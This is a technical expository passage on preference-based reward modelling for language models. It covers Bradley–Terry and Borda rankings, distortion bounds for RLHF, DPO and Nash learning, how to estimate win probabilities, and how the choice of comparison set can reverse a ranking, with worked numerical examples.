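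Larger batches widen the gaps between scores, which makes the order easier to learn, but they also concentrate the data on comparisons with the very best responses, so mediocre responses are seldom compared with each other. In a synthetic experiment, large N gave higher accuracy when training pairs were scarce. With at least 8,192 pairs, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. On responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to real prompts, small N matched large N when there were more pairs but did not beat it. There, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and required half as many generated responses.

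Disagreement would make N affect the order as well as the spacing. Pukdee and colleagues don't treat this case, but their derivation extends to it. Suppose that a random annotator judges each batch and that the rejected response is a fresh draw. With $F_c(y)$ for the percentile in context $c$, the learned score is

$$r(y) = \log \mathbb{E}_c\big[F_c(y)^{N-1}\big] + \text{constant}.$$

For N = 2, this is the Borda order. As N grows, the contexts in which a response ranks near the top count for more. For example, one response might be at the 60th percentile for every annotator, and another at the 95th for half of them and the 15th for the rest. With N = 2, the first response wins, 0.60 to 0.55. With N = 4, the formula averages the cubes of the percentiles, and the second response wins, 0.43 to 0.22. A developer who changes N to make training more efficient may therefore also change how the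 reward model resolves disagreements among annotators.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

A different training method would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses and two equally likely contexts. The first response always has utility 0. In one possible world, the second has utility 3 in one context and −1 in the other, for a mean of 1. In another, its utilities are 1 and −3, for a mean of −1.

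In both worlds, each response wins half the comparisons. A deterministic method therefore receives the same data and must produce the same scores, even though the correct order differs. The same argument applies to distributional preference learning, which also trains only on comparisons.

This problem arises whenever some annotators prefer $y$ and others prefer $z$. Multiplying the utilities of everyone who prefers $y$ by a large enough number gives $y$ the higher mean utility, and doing the same for the other group puts $z$ ahead. Neither change affects a noiseless comparison. The Borda order may still match the order of mean utilities, but we can't confirm this from comparisons alone.

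Pairwise data can also fail to show how many people like each response best. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second population, half the people rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but Y is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. For this reason, as Kim and colleagues point out, no method that uses only pairwise win probabilities can always return each response in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Win probabilities can only limit what that number could be. If a response wins 30% of its comparisons with some rival, for example, at most 30% of people can have it as their favourite.

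The same limitation sets Borda apart from other voting rules that award points according to a response's position in each voter's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pairwise win probabilities determine the result of such a rule only if the points fall by equal steps from one position to the next, as they do under Borda. A developer with only pairwise data could still use a different kind of rule, such as Copeland's, which counts how many other responses a response beats by a majority.

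### How much utility the averaging can cost

Gölz and colleagues use an alignment method's distortion to measure how much average utility it can lose. Distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means that the policy always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(y)-u(z))\big)$, with $\beta$ as before. The results depend on

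$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

$D$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. It measures how far $\sigma$ is from a straight line over that range. If $\sigma$ were straight, $D$ would be 1 and one could recover average utilities from average win probabilities. For large $\beta$, $D$ is close to $\beta/2$. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value by assuming that a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, which gives $\beta \approx 4.6$ and $D \approx 2.34$.

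They compare three methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model and then a policy that maximises its score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and it has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no permitted rival policy beats more than half the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from the reference policy, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over responses. The bounds depend on whether such a limit applies:

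| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| Nash learning | Exactly $D$ | Exactly $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population in which either response is equally likely to win any comparison. Take $\beta = 4.6$ and suppose that 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority chooses against it about 61% of the time, so the special response wins about half of its comparisons. Its mean utility is 0.19, while every other response has a mean of 0.08. The special response can't be identified from the data,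 so when there are many responses, any method will almost always fail to select it. Making the majority's preference weaker and the minority smaller brings the ratio up to 2.34.

RLHF has a higher upper bound because the response with the highest Borda score has only been shown to do well against an average opponent. The proof compares both this response and the one with the highest mean utility with that opponent, and incurs a factor of $D$ each time. The proof for Nash learning incurs the factor only once, because the policy with the highest mean utility is one of the permitted rivals. At $\beta = 4.6$, the upper bound for RLHF is about 5.5. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice that of Nash learning.

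A KL limit can make RLHF much worse when the comparisons contain many responses that the policy is not free to use. Gölz and colleagues construct a case that can be illustrated with $\beta = 4.6$ and three responses, called excellent, decent and niche. A 96% majority values them at 1, 0.22 and 0, while the other 4% value only the niche response, at 1. The mean utilities are 0.96, 0.21 and 0.04. Suppose nearly all comparisons include the excellent response. The decent response wins 4.6% of its comparisons with the excellent one, and the niche response wins 4.9%, so the niche response gets the higher score. The decent response would beat the niche one about 70% of the time if they were compared directly, but that pair appears too rarely to affect the scores.

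Without a KL limit, the policy would produce the excellent response, and the mistake would do no harm. But if the reference policy almost never produces that response, the limit prevents the trained policy from producing it often. The trained policy then produces the niche response instead of the decent one and loses a factor of about five. With a higher $\beta$, an exponentially smaller minority can cause the same mistake, so the worst case grows exponentially.

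This construction needs the comparisons to come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions are the same. They prove that the distortion has no upper limit for any positive $\beta$ if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. All these bounds describe worst cases, so they show that the way developers choose pairs can cause a large loss, but they don't estimate the loss in any actual dataset.

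### Strategies that come second on every prompt

Similar losses can occur when all annotators agree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a language model that knows several strategies for answering but can't always tell which one suits a prompt. In their simplest example, the model must use the same strategy for three prompts. Comparisons reveal which strategy gives the better response to each prompt. One set of utilities that fits the example is:

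| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| $s_B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| $s_C$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |

Under Borda scoring, a strategy gets 2 points for coming first on a prompt and 1 for coming second. $s_C$ has the highest total utility because it does almost as well as $s_A$ on the first two prompts and much better on the third. But it never comes first, so $s_A$ wins on Borda points.

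The reward model takes the prompt as input here, so the prompt is not hidden context. But noiseless comparisons show only the order of the strategies on each prompt. A Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on large scores therefore gives first, second and third place evenly spaced scores on every prompt, and summing those scores across prompts reproduces the Borda ranking.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is often like $s_C$. A model that rechecks its work writes a slightly worse answer when its first attempt was right, and a much better one when it was wrong. To test which style would be favored in preference data, they chose 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports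 only half of the argument, because the test left out cases in which backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. Also, no human judged the pairs.

They also prove that, with noiseless comparisons, the worst-case distortion of any method grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies if a model faces far more prompts than it has strategies. Gölz and colleagues get bounds that do not grow with the number of options because they assume that annotators make informative mistakes, choosing less consistently when the difference in utility is small.

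Zhao and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds well enough to rely on. They also show that another common model of noise removes the benefit. If the chance of choosing each response is proportional to its utility, utilities of 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same choice probabilities as 0.5 and 1, so comparisons don't reveal which prompts matter most. Under this model, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. The moderate bound of 2.34 therefore depends on how people make mistakes as well as how much they disagree.

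### What other data would add

Ratings let a developer recover mean utility, but only if everyone uses the same scale and reports honestly. Developers may not need a rating for every response. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of numerical questions is enough to keep the distortion below a constant. That number grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. In practice, annotators might flag especially poor responses or say how much better one response is than another.

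Annotators can also give some of this information by declaring ties. In the example with three strategies, suppose they declare a tie whenever two utilities differ by less than 0.2, and each tied strategy gets half a point. Then $s_C$ ties with $s_A$ on the first two prompts, so its total rises to 4 points and $s_A$'s falls to 3. Zhao and colleagues expect this approach to work only for a narrow set of tasks, where a coarse measure of success is enough.

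Asking each user for several comparisons can help if the training method considers that user's answers together. For example, a user who always chooses the special response in the coin-toss population probably belongs to the minority that values it highly. RLHF and Nash learning ignore such patterns, and Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion of both methods can therefore be as high as $D$, however many comparisons each user makes.

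Recording the context would let a developer train a separate reward model for each group, but combining the models' scores would again require a common unit.

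## Estimating win probabilities from a reward model

Counting wins avoids the need for a common unit. But to know a candidate's expected win probability exactly, one would have to score every response in the comparison set. When that set is everything the reference policy could write, developers have to estimate the probability from a sample. For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw K responses, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, at random from the comparison set.
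2. Score the candidate and all K responses in every context, for instance with each reward model in an ensemble.
3. Within each context, count 1 for every response that the candidate outscores, one half for every tie and 0 for every loss, and divide the total by K.
4. Average the results over contexts, using each context's weight $w_c$.

$$\widehat{W}(y) = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r_c(y) > r_c(z_k)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r_c(y) = r_c(z_k)\}\Big]$$

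A developer can compare all n candidates against the same K responses, so ranking them takes n + K scores per context. Comparing the scores takes almost no compute. Generating the K extra responses usually takes the most, but a developer can avoid this by using the candidates themselves as the comparison set.

### How large the error is

With one context and no ties, each comparison is an independent trial that the candidate wins with probability $p$. The standard error of the estimate, which measures its typical distance from the true value, is

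$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and K = 100, the standard error is 0.05, so the true value usually lies within about 0.10 of the estimate. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,500 opponents. Ties can only reduce the error, because half a point is closer to the average than a win or a loss.

The error in comparing two candidates is also smaller if both face the same opponents. Suppose one candidate has a win probability of 0.55 and another 0.50. With a separate sample of 100 opponents for each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so the weaker candidate will often get the higher estimate. If each response has a single score and both candidates face the same 100 opponents, only opponents that score between the two candidates affect the difference. The standard error falls to about 0.02, and the weaker candidate can never get the higher estimate. The two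 tie if no opponent scores between them, which happens about 0.6% of the time in this example.

Adding opponents doesn't reduce the error from sampling contexts. In the college-admissions example, response A wins only among low-income users, so its estimated win probability from 10 sampled users is the share of them who are low-income. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.13, however many opponents A faces.

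Reusing responses can make an estimate look more precise than it is. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), a working paper on comparing systems with a language model as judge, forms 111,400 pairs from 480 responses. If those pairs were independent, the formula above would give a standard error of about 0.0015 at $p = 0.5$. But each response appears in hundreds of pairs, so one unusual response affects all of those results, and Sood warns against computing confidence intervals as if the pairs were independent.

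These errors do not include the reward model's own mistakes. Comparing the candidate with a million opponents would measure almost exactly how often it gets the higher score, but that rate may still differ from how often people would prefer it.

### Hard wins and soft wins

The procedure above counts hard wins, in which the response with the higher score takes the whole point. A soft win instead gives the candidate the Bradley–Terry probability of winning, $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$. Here is a candidate with a score of 2.0 against four opponents:

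| Opponent's score | Hard win | Soft win | Soft win, all scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves the hard average at 0.75 but raises the soft average from 0.60 to 0.68. The narrow lead over the first opponent counts as a full win in the hard average but only slightly more than half a win in the soft average.

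For a reward model trained on comparisons, soft wins can recover how often annotators prefer a response, while hard wins show its percentile among the learned scores. In the admissions example, the model learned scores of −0.97 for A, 0.97 for B and 0 for C. B outscores both rivals, so its hard average is 1. Its soft average is 0.80, exactly the share of comparisons that B won among annotators. The two match because training makes the predicted wins for each response add up to the observed wins. This match requires the ideal conditions of the previous section and the same opponents as in training.

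Soft wins also vary less from one opponent to the next. In the table, the standard deviation is 0.43 for hard wins and 0.23 for soft wins. With 100 such opponents, the standard errors would be about 0.043 and 0.023. The smaller standard errors do not necessarily make candidates easier to tell apart, because soft wins also shrink the differences between them.

### How the scale of the scores affects soft wins

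With one score and one prompt, hard and soft wins rank candidates in the same order at any scale, apart from ties. Over several contexts, the scale can change the ranking. Multiply every score by a positive factor $s$, so that the soft average becomes

$$W_s(y) = \mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\sigma\big(s\,(r_c(y) - r_c(z))\big)\big].$$

Near zero, $\sigma(t)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$. When $s$ is small, therefore,

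$$W_s(y) \approx \frac12 + \frac{s}{4}\big(M(y) - \overline{M}_Q\big),$$

where $\overline{M}_Q$ is the average mean reward of the comparison set. Since $\overline{M}_Q$ is the same for every candidate, soft wins rank candidates by mean reward unless their means are equal. When $s$ is very large, $\sigma$ is close to 1 for any lead and close to 0 for any deficit, and it is exactly one half for a tie. Soft wins then become hard wins.

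The admissions example passes from one ranking to the other. Using the utilities of the two groups as scores, the soft averages against the other two responses are:

| Scale factor | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 0.66 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 0.203 | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| Hard wins | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The order is A, C, B below a scale factor of about 0.66, matching the ranking by mean utility, and B, C, A above it, matching the ranking by hard wins. C's win probability stays at 0.5 because C lies halfway between A and B for both groups, so its lead over one always cancels its deficit against the other. The threshold is higher than the earlier figure of about 0.5 for a direct contest between A and B because high-income users prefer B to C only half as strongly as they prefer B to A.

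A developer who averages soft wins over several reward models may therefore be ranking by something close to mean reward without intending to. Soft wins also don't fully remove differences in scale between models. Suppose that in the earlier ensemble, where scores range from −10 to 10 on one model and from −1 to 1 on the other, a candidate leads an opponent by 5 points on the first model and trails by 0.5 on the second. Its average over the two models is 0.5 with hard wins but 0.69 with soft wins.

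The scale of the scores often depends on how the developer built the training data. In the simplest case that Pukdee and colleagues studied, developers pair a best-of-N response with a newly sampled one. The score differences are then 15 times as large with N = 16 as with N = 2, even if the responses and the annotators' tastes are the same.

One remedy is to fit the scale to comparisons with trusted labels. Sood fits the slope $b$ of a logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-bz})$, where $z$ is the difference between two scores. The fitted curve turns score differences into win probabilities for many unlabelled comparisons. In a reanalysis of public data, GPT-4.1-nano scored responses from 0 to 1 and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels. The fitted slope was 4.26, so a lead of 0.1 means a win probability of about 60%, whereas the unadjusted formula would give 52.5%. The labelled sample is small, so Sood recommends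 refitting the curve on different parts of it and adding the resulting variation to the standard error. The fit can also fail on new kinds of prompts if the relation between scores and preferences changes.

The same data support counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the responses a score of exactly 0.85. When two responses tied, GPT-5 preferred each about half the time, and when the scores differed, it agreed with GPT-4.1-nano in 73.6% of cases. Among 49 pairs that answered the same prompt, 47% tied. For a system nearly identical to the baseline, 12 of 14 pairs tied, and counting each tie as half a win correctly keeps the estimated win rate near 0.5. No human judged these responses, so the figures show agreement between two language models.

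### Comparing every candidate with one reference response

A developer can avoid sampling many opponents by choosing one reference response for each prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the score

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of the reference response. It is the logarithm of a soft win against a single opponent. Subtracting the reference reward removes any constant that the reward model has added for that prompt, which would otherwise change the result of a nonlinear transformation.

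The logarithm comes from how reinforcement learning uses rewards. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$, the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$. Wang and colleagues want this probability to be proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good})^{1/\gamma}$ instead, where a good response is one people would prefer to the reference. The two expressions match if $u$ is the logarithm of $P(\text{good})$. Under Bradley–Terry, that logarithm is the formula above.

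This transformation greatly reduces the benefit of improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\gamma = 1$, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies it by about 1.01. The transformation doesn't change which response best-of-n selects with one reward model, because it preserves the order of the scores.

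With several objectives, adding the transformed rewards multiplies the win probabilities. If judgments on the objectives are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that it is good on all of them. Ranking by this product can differ from ranking by expected win probability, which averages across objectives. Suppose one response beats its reference 50% of the time on helpfulness and 100% of the time on harmlessness, while another beats it 72% of the time on both. The first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.72, but the second has the higher product, 0.52 against 0.50.

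The results depend heavily on the reference. If it is too weak, nearly every candidate beats it and the transformed rewards are all close to zero. If it is too strong, the transformation is nearly linear, and adding the transformed rewards is much like adding the raw ones. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they generated 64 responses to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their rewards, so this version still requires sampling. They tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with reward models of 220 million parameters. At every strength of the KL penalty, the transformed sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the raw sum did, according to a separate evaluator model.

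### Training a model to predict wins

Another way to avoid sampling opponents is to predict the expected win probability directly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) split each comparison into two training examples, pairing the prompt with the chosen response, labeled "win", and with the rejected response, labeled "loss". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from the prompt and that response alone.

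With unlimited data and opponents drawn at random, the classifier's best prediction for a response is the share of comparisons that it wins, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it does hold, Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the log-odds of winning:

$$\log\frac{P(y \text{ wins})}{1-P(y \text{ wins})} \;\geq\; r(y) - \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[e^{r(z)}\big].$$

The bound can be loose. For the candidate with a score of 2.0 and the four opponents in the earlier table, it guarantees a win probability of at least 49%, while the soft average is 60%.

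Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models by using each to select the best of 500 responses. Another reward model supplied the labels, which let them control how many were wrong. As the share of wrong labels increased towards 38%, the classifiers lost less quality than the Bradley–Terry models. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated labels contained random mistakes but reflected only one set of preferences, so the experiments do not test disagreement between people.

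Scoring a new response takes only one run of the classifier, but the developer can't change the opponents without retraining. The method also gives misleading scores when stronger responses tend to face stronger opponents. An excellent response that usually faces other excellent ones may win only half its comparisons, and the classifier will rate it the same as a mediocre response that usually faces other mediocre ones. A Bradley–Terry model can correct for this because it uses both responses in each pair.

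### Models that output a distribution of scores

A reward model can also give a probability for each possible score instead of a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 9 and takes their probabilities from a language model's own predictions for the nine digits. If $p_y(s)$ is the probability that response $y$ receives the rating $s$, the chance that it outscores $z$ is

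$$P(y \text{ beats } z) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_y(s) \sum_{t<s} p_z(t).$$

This formula counts a tie as a loss for both responses. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 5 and a 50% chance of a 6, each beats the other with probability 0.25. Adding half the probability of equal ratings raises both win probabilities to 0.5.

Since each response now has several possible scores, mean reward and win probability can disagree even with one reward model and one prompt. A response with a 40% chance of a 9 and a 60% chance of a 4 has a mean rating of 6, so it ranks above a response that is certain to get a 5, but it beats that response only 40% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains the model on win probabilities but then ranks responses by mean rating. Ranking by the most probable rating instead reduced performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced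 so many ties.

The calculation takes little compute beyond one model run per response, but it assumes the two ratings are independent. The assumption fails if the spread comes from differences between annotators who would each rate both responses. Suppose strict annotators would give one response a 4 and another a 3, while an equal number of lenient annotators would give them an 8 and a 7. Everyone prefers the first response, but the formula gives it a win probability of 0.75 because it also compares strict ratings of the first with lenient ratings of the second.

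### Asking a judge to compare pairs

A pairwise judge reads a prompt together with two responses and gives the probability that the first is better. It doesn't have to assign each response a score, so it can represent preferences that no set of scores could fit, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. However, every comparison requires another run of the model. Comparing every pair of $n$ candidates takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. A sequential knockout, which compares the current winner with each new candidate in turn, takes only $n - 1$. The table below also includes a reward model that scores the candidates and 100 sampled opponents.

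| Candidates | Reward-model scores, 100 opponents | Full table of pairs | Sequential knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 116 | 120 | 15 |
| 64 | 164 | 2,016 | 63 |

Using a pairwise judge to compare 16 candidates with 100 outside opponents would take 1,600 runs, while the reward model would need 116. Judges can also favour whichever response comes first, one of several biases that Sood lists. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant preference for one position, but doubles the number of runs.

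The knockout takes little compute because it does not estimate win probabilities, and its winner may not have the highest win probability. In the earlier example of J, K and L, J wins a knockout if the judge always picks the majority's choice, even though K has the highest expected win probability. If preferences form a cycle, as with A, B and C above, the last candidate to enter always wins.

Random mistakes are also a greater problem in a knockout, since one loss eliminates a candidate. Suppose the best of 16 candidates wins each comparison with probability 0.9. If the winner of each comparison faces the next candidate and the best candidate comes first, it must win 15 times in a row, which happens only about 21% of the time. A bracket that pairs off the candidates in rounds also takes 15 comparisons, but the best candidate needs only four wins and succeeds about 66% of the time.

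Reading both responses together doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained both kinds of model from the same language models. They used ordinary preference data and also Crome, their method of adding artificial pairs that teach a model which differences matter. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses:

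| Language model | Pairwise, ordinary data | Bradley–Terry, ordinary data | Pairwise, Crome | Bradley–Terry, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 79.1% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 72.7% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 65.5% | 70.7% | 72.5% |

The pairwise models did better than the Bradley–Terry models with the two larger language models and worse with the smallest. For Gemma-2-9B, the training data mattered more than the choice between pairwise and Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry model that Srivastava and colleagues trained with Crome was more accurate than the pairwise model trained on ordinary data, and it needs only one run per response.

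### Comparing whole policies by volume

Policies can also be ranked by their win probability against all possible policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study a setting in which several people have different rewards for the same sequence of decisions. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a region with flat sides. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies the person considers worse than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope.

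Dividing the volume on that side by the total volume gives the policy's percentile for that person. Averaging the percentiles over people gives the policy's expected win probability against a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change any percentile.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on a simulation in which an inspector can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. They sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a curve to each person's distribution of rewards. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse and had randomly assigned reward scales. The policy with the highest total reward nearly ignored one person. Its Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well, was 0.44, compared with 0.02 for the policy with the highest average percentile. The average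 percentile does not depend on the reward scales, which was an advantage here because the scales did not reflect what anyone had at stake.

Finding the policy with the highest average percentile is harder than evaluating a given one. Alamdari and colleagues use an optimisation method that rounds the rewards, and they suspect that no efficient exact algorithm exists. Their simulation has 243 states, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10 billion different texts in its first two tokens, each a separate state. Developers therefore compare a few trained language models by sampling their responses to the same prompts and counting wins.

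## How the comparison set changes the ranking

The choice of comparison set can change which candidate ranks first by win probability. A candidate's win probability depends on the responses it is compared against, so the same response might have a win probability of 0.9 against one set and 0.3 against another. Its mean reward does not depend on any other candidate once its scores are fixed.

With one score per candidate and one prompt, no choice of opponents can reverse the order of two candidates. With several contexts, it can.

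### A third response that reverses the first two

A language model writes two new responses, A and B, to one prompt. A ranks above B in 60% of contexts and below it in the other 40%, so A leads. The model then writes another response, D. The order from best to worst is A, B, D in the 60% of contexts where A beats B, and B, D, A in the other 40%.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against D | Win probability against the other two |
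|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

With D added, B leads A in expected win probability by 0.7 to 0.6, although preferences between A and B haven't changed. Every context ranks B above D, while only 60% rank A above D, so adding D helps B more. Adding D doesn't change the mean rewards of A and B. If the larger group scores A, B and D at 1, 0 and −1, and the smaller group scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5, the means of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4 with or without D.

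The reversal depends on how much of the comparison set D makes up. If D's share is $f$, and a response ties with itself, then

$$W(A) - W(B) = 0.1(1-f) - 0.4f = 0.1 - 0.5f,$$

so B overtakes A once D exceeds 20% of the set.

A mean reward is independent of other responses only if the scores are. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that learned scores depend on the responses in the training data. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on comparisons of A with B scores A 0.41 higher than B, but one trained equally on all three pairs of A, B and D scores B about 0.31 higher than A. Adding D to a batch at selection time doesn't change either model's scores for A and B.

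Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) produced this reversal in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They generated 2,048 comparisons of favourite colours from a population with the same rankings as above, fitted a reward model and trained the language model to maximise its score. When offered two colours, the trained model almost always named the majority's favourite, but when the third colour was added, it almost always named the other of the two.

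In voting theory, this behaviour violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom of Arrow's that Maskin relaxes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the violation as a defect. Maskin's defence of Borda scoring implies that D is relevant, because the smaller group places D between B and A, which is some evidence that it cares more about the choice between A and B than the larger group does. But his relaxed axiom doesn't always lead to Borda scoring. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy it and other reasonable criteria but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, with more than three candidates, Borda is the only rule that satisfies the relaxed axiom, treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences.

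Maskin's argument is weaker for sampled responses than for elections, because the number of responses between B and A depends on what the language model happened to generate. If it had generated ten paraphrases of D, the smaller group would appear to care far more about the difference between A and B, even though its members' preferences would be the same.

### Near-duplicates in a sampled set

Suppose a batch of 16 responses contains only versions of A, B and D, and versions of the same answer tie with each other on average. The A responses have the highest win probability if the batch has three versions of D, but the B responses do if it has four.

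Halpern and colleagues explain that responses generated by language models tend to cluster around a few answers and differ within each cluster in wording, order or length. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to identify. Their paper describes a requirement for reward learning called robustness to approximate clones. A near-copy of a response should receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it should barely change the reward of any other response. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not meet this requirement.

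One remedy is to weight the training comparisons. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If another version of D is added, most of its weight then comes from the versions already present. The method is provably robust if preferences change smoothly between similar responses. However, a developer must first choose how to represent responses numerically and how to measure the distance between them, and these choices determine how much weight D gets. If D's region covers more than a fifth of the space, B can still come first.

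Whether to remove duplicates depends on what the comparison set represents. If it represents the distinct answers available, four versions of D should count once. If it represents what the reference policy would write, the estimate should reflect how often the policy writes D, so removing duplicates would bias the result.

### Majority winners that lose on expected wins

A candidate that beats every other candidate by a majority is called a Condorcet winner. A is a Condorcet winner and ranks first in 60% of contexts, but it loses to B on expected wins, as J lost to K in an earlier example.

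The comparison set can change the ranking even when annotators have the same values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which annotators would all value responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 if they thought carefully, but some differences are harder to notice than others. For instance, B and C might have the same structure, so C's mistake stands out beside B, while A has a different structure and is harder to compare with either. The log odds that an annotator picks the better response are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, for a positive $\varepsilon$, so the majority picks the better response in every pair.

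If $\varepsilon$ is small and the developer samples the three pairs equally, each fitted Bradley–Terry score is approximately the sum of the response's log-odds against the others, divided by three. That gives $2\varepsilon/3$ for A, $4\varepsilon/3$ for B and $-2\varepsilon$ for C. Shifting the scale so that C scores 0 gives

$$r(A) = \frac{8\varepsilon}{3}, \qquad r(B) = \frac{10\varepsilon}{3}, \qquad r(C) = 0.$$

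The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and usually wins their comparison. The order is the same at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, where A beats each rival about 60% of the time and B beats C about 88% of the time. A's expected win probability is then 0.60 and B's is 0.64. More data of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from which differences people notice.

The reversal would be impossible if the Bradley–Terry model described the choices exactly. The log-odds of A over C would then equal the sum of the other two log-odds, $6\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and A would rank first against any comparison set. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that, under Bradley–Terry, the same policy maximises the win rate against every possible opponent.

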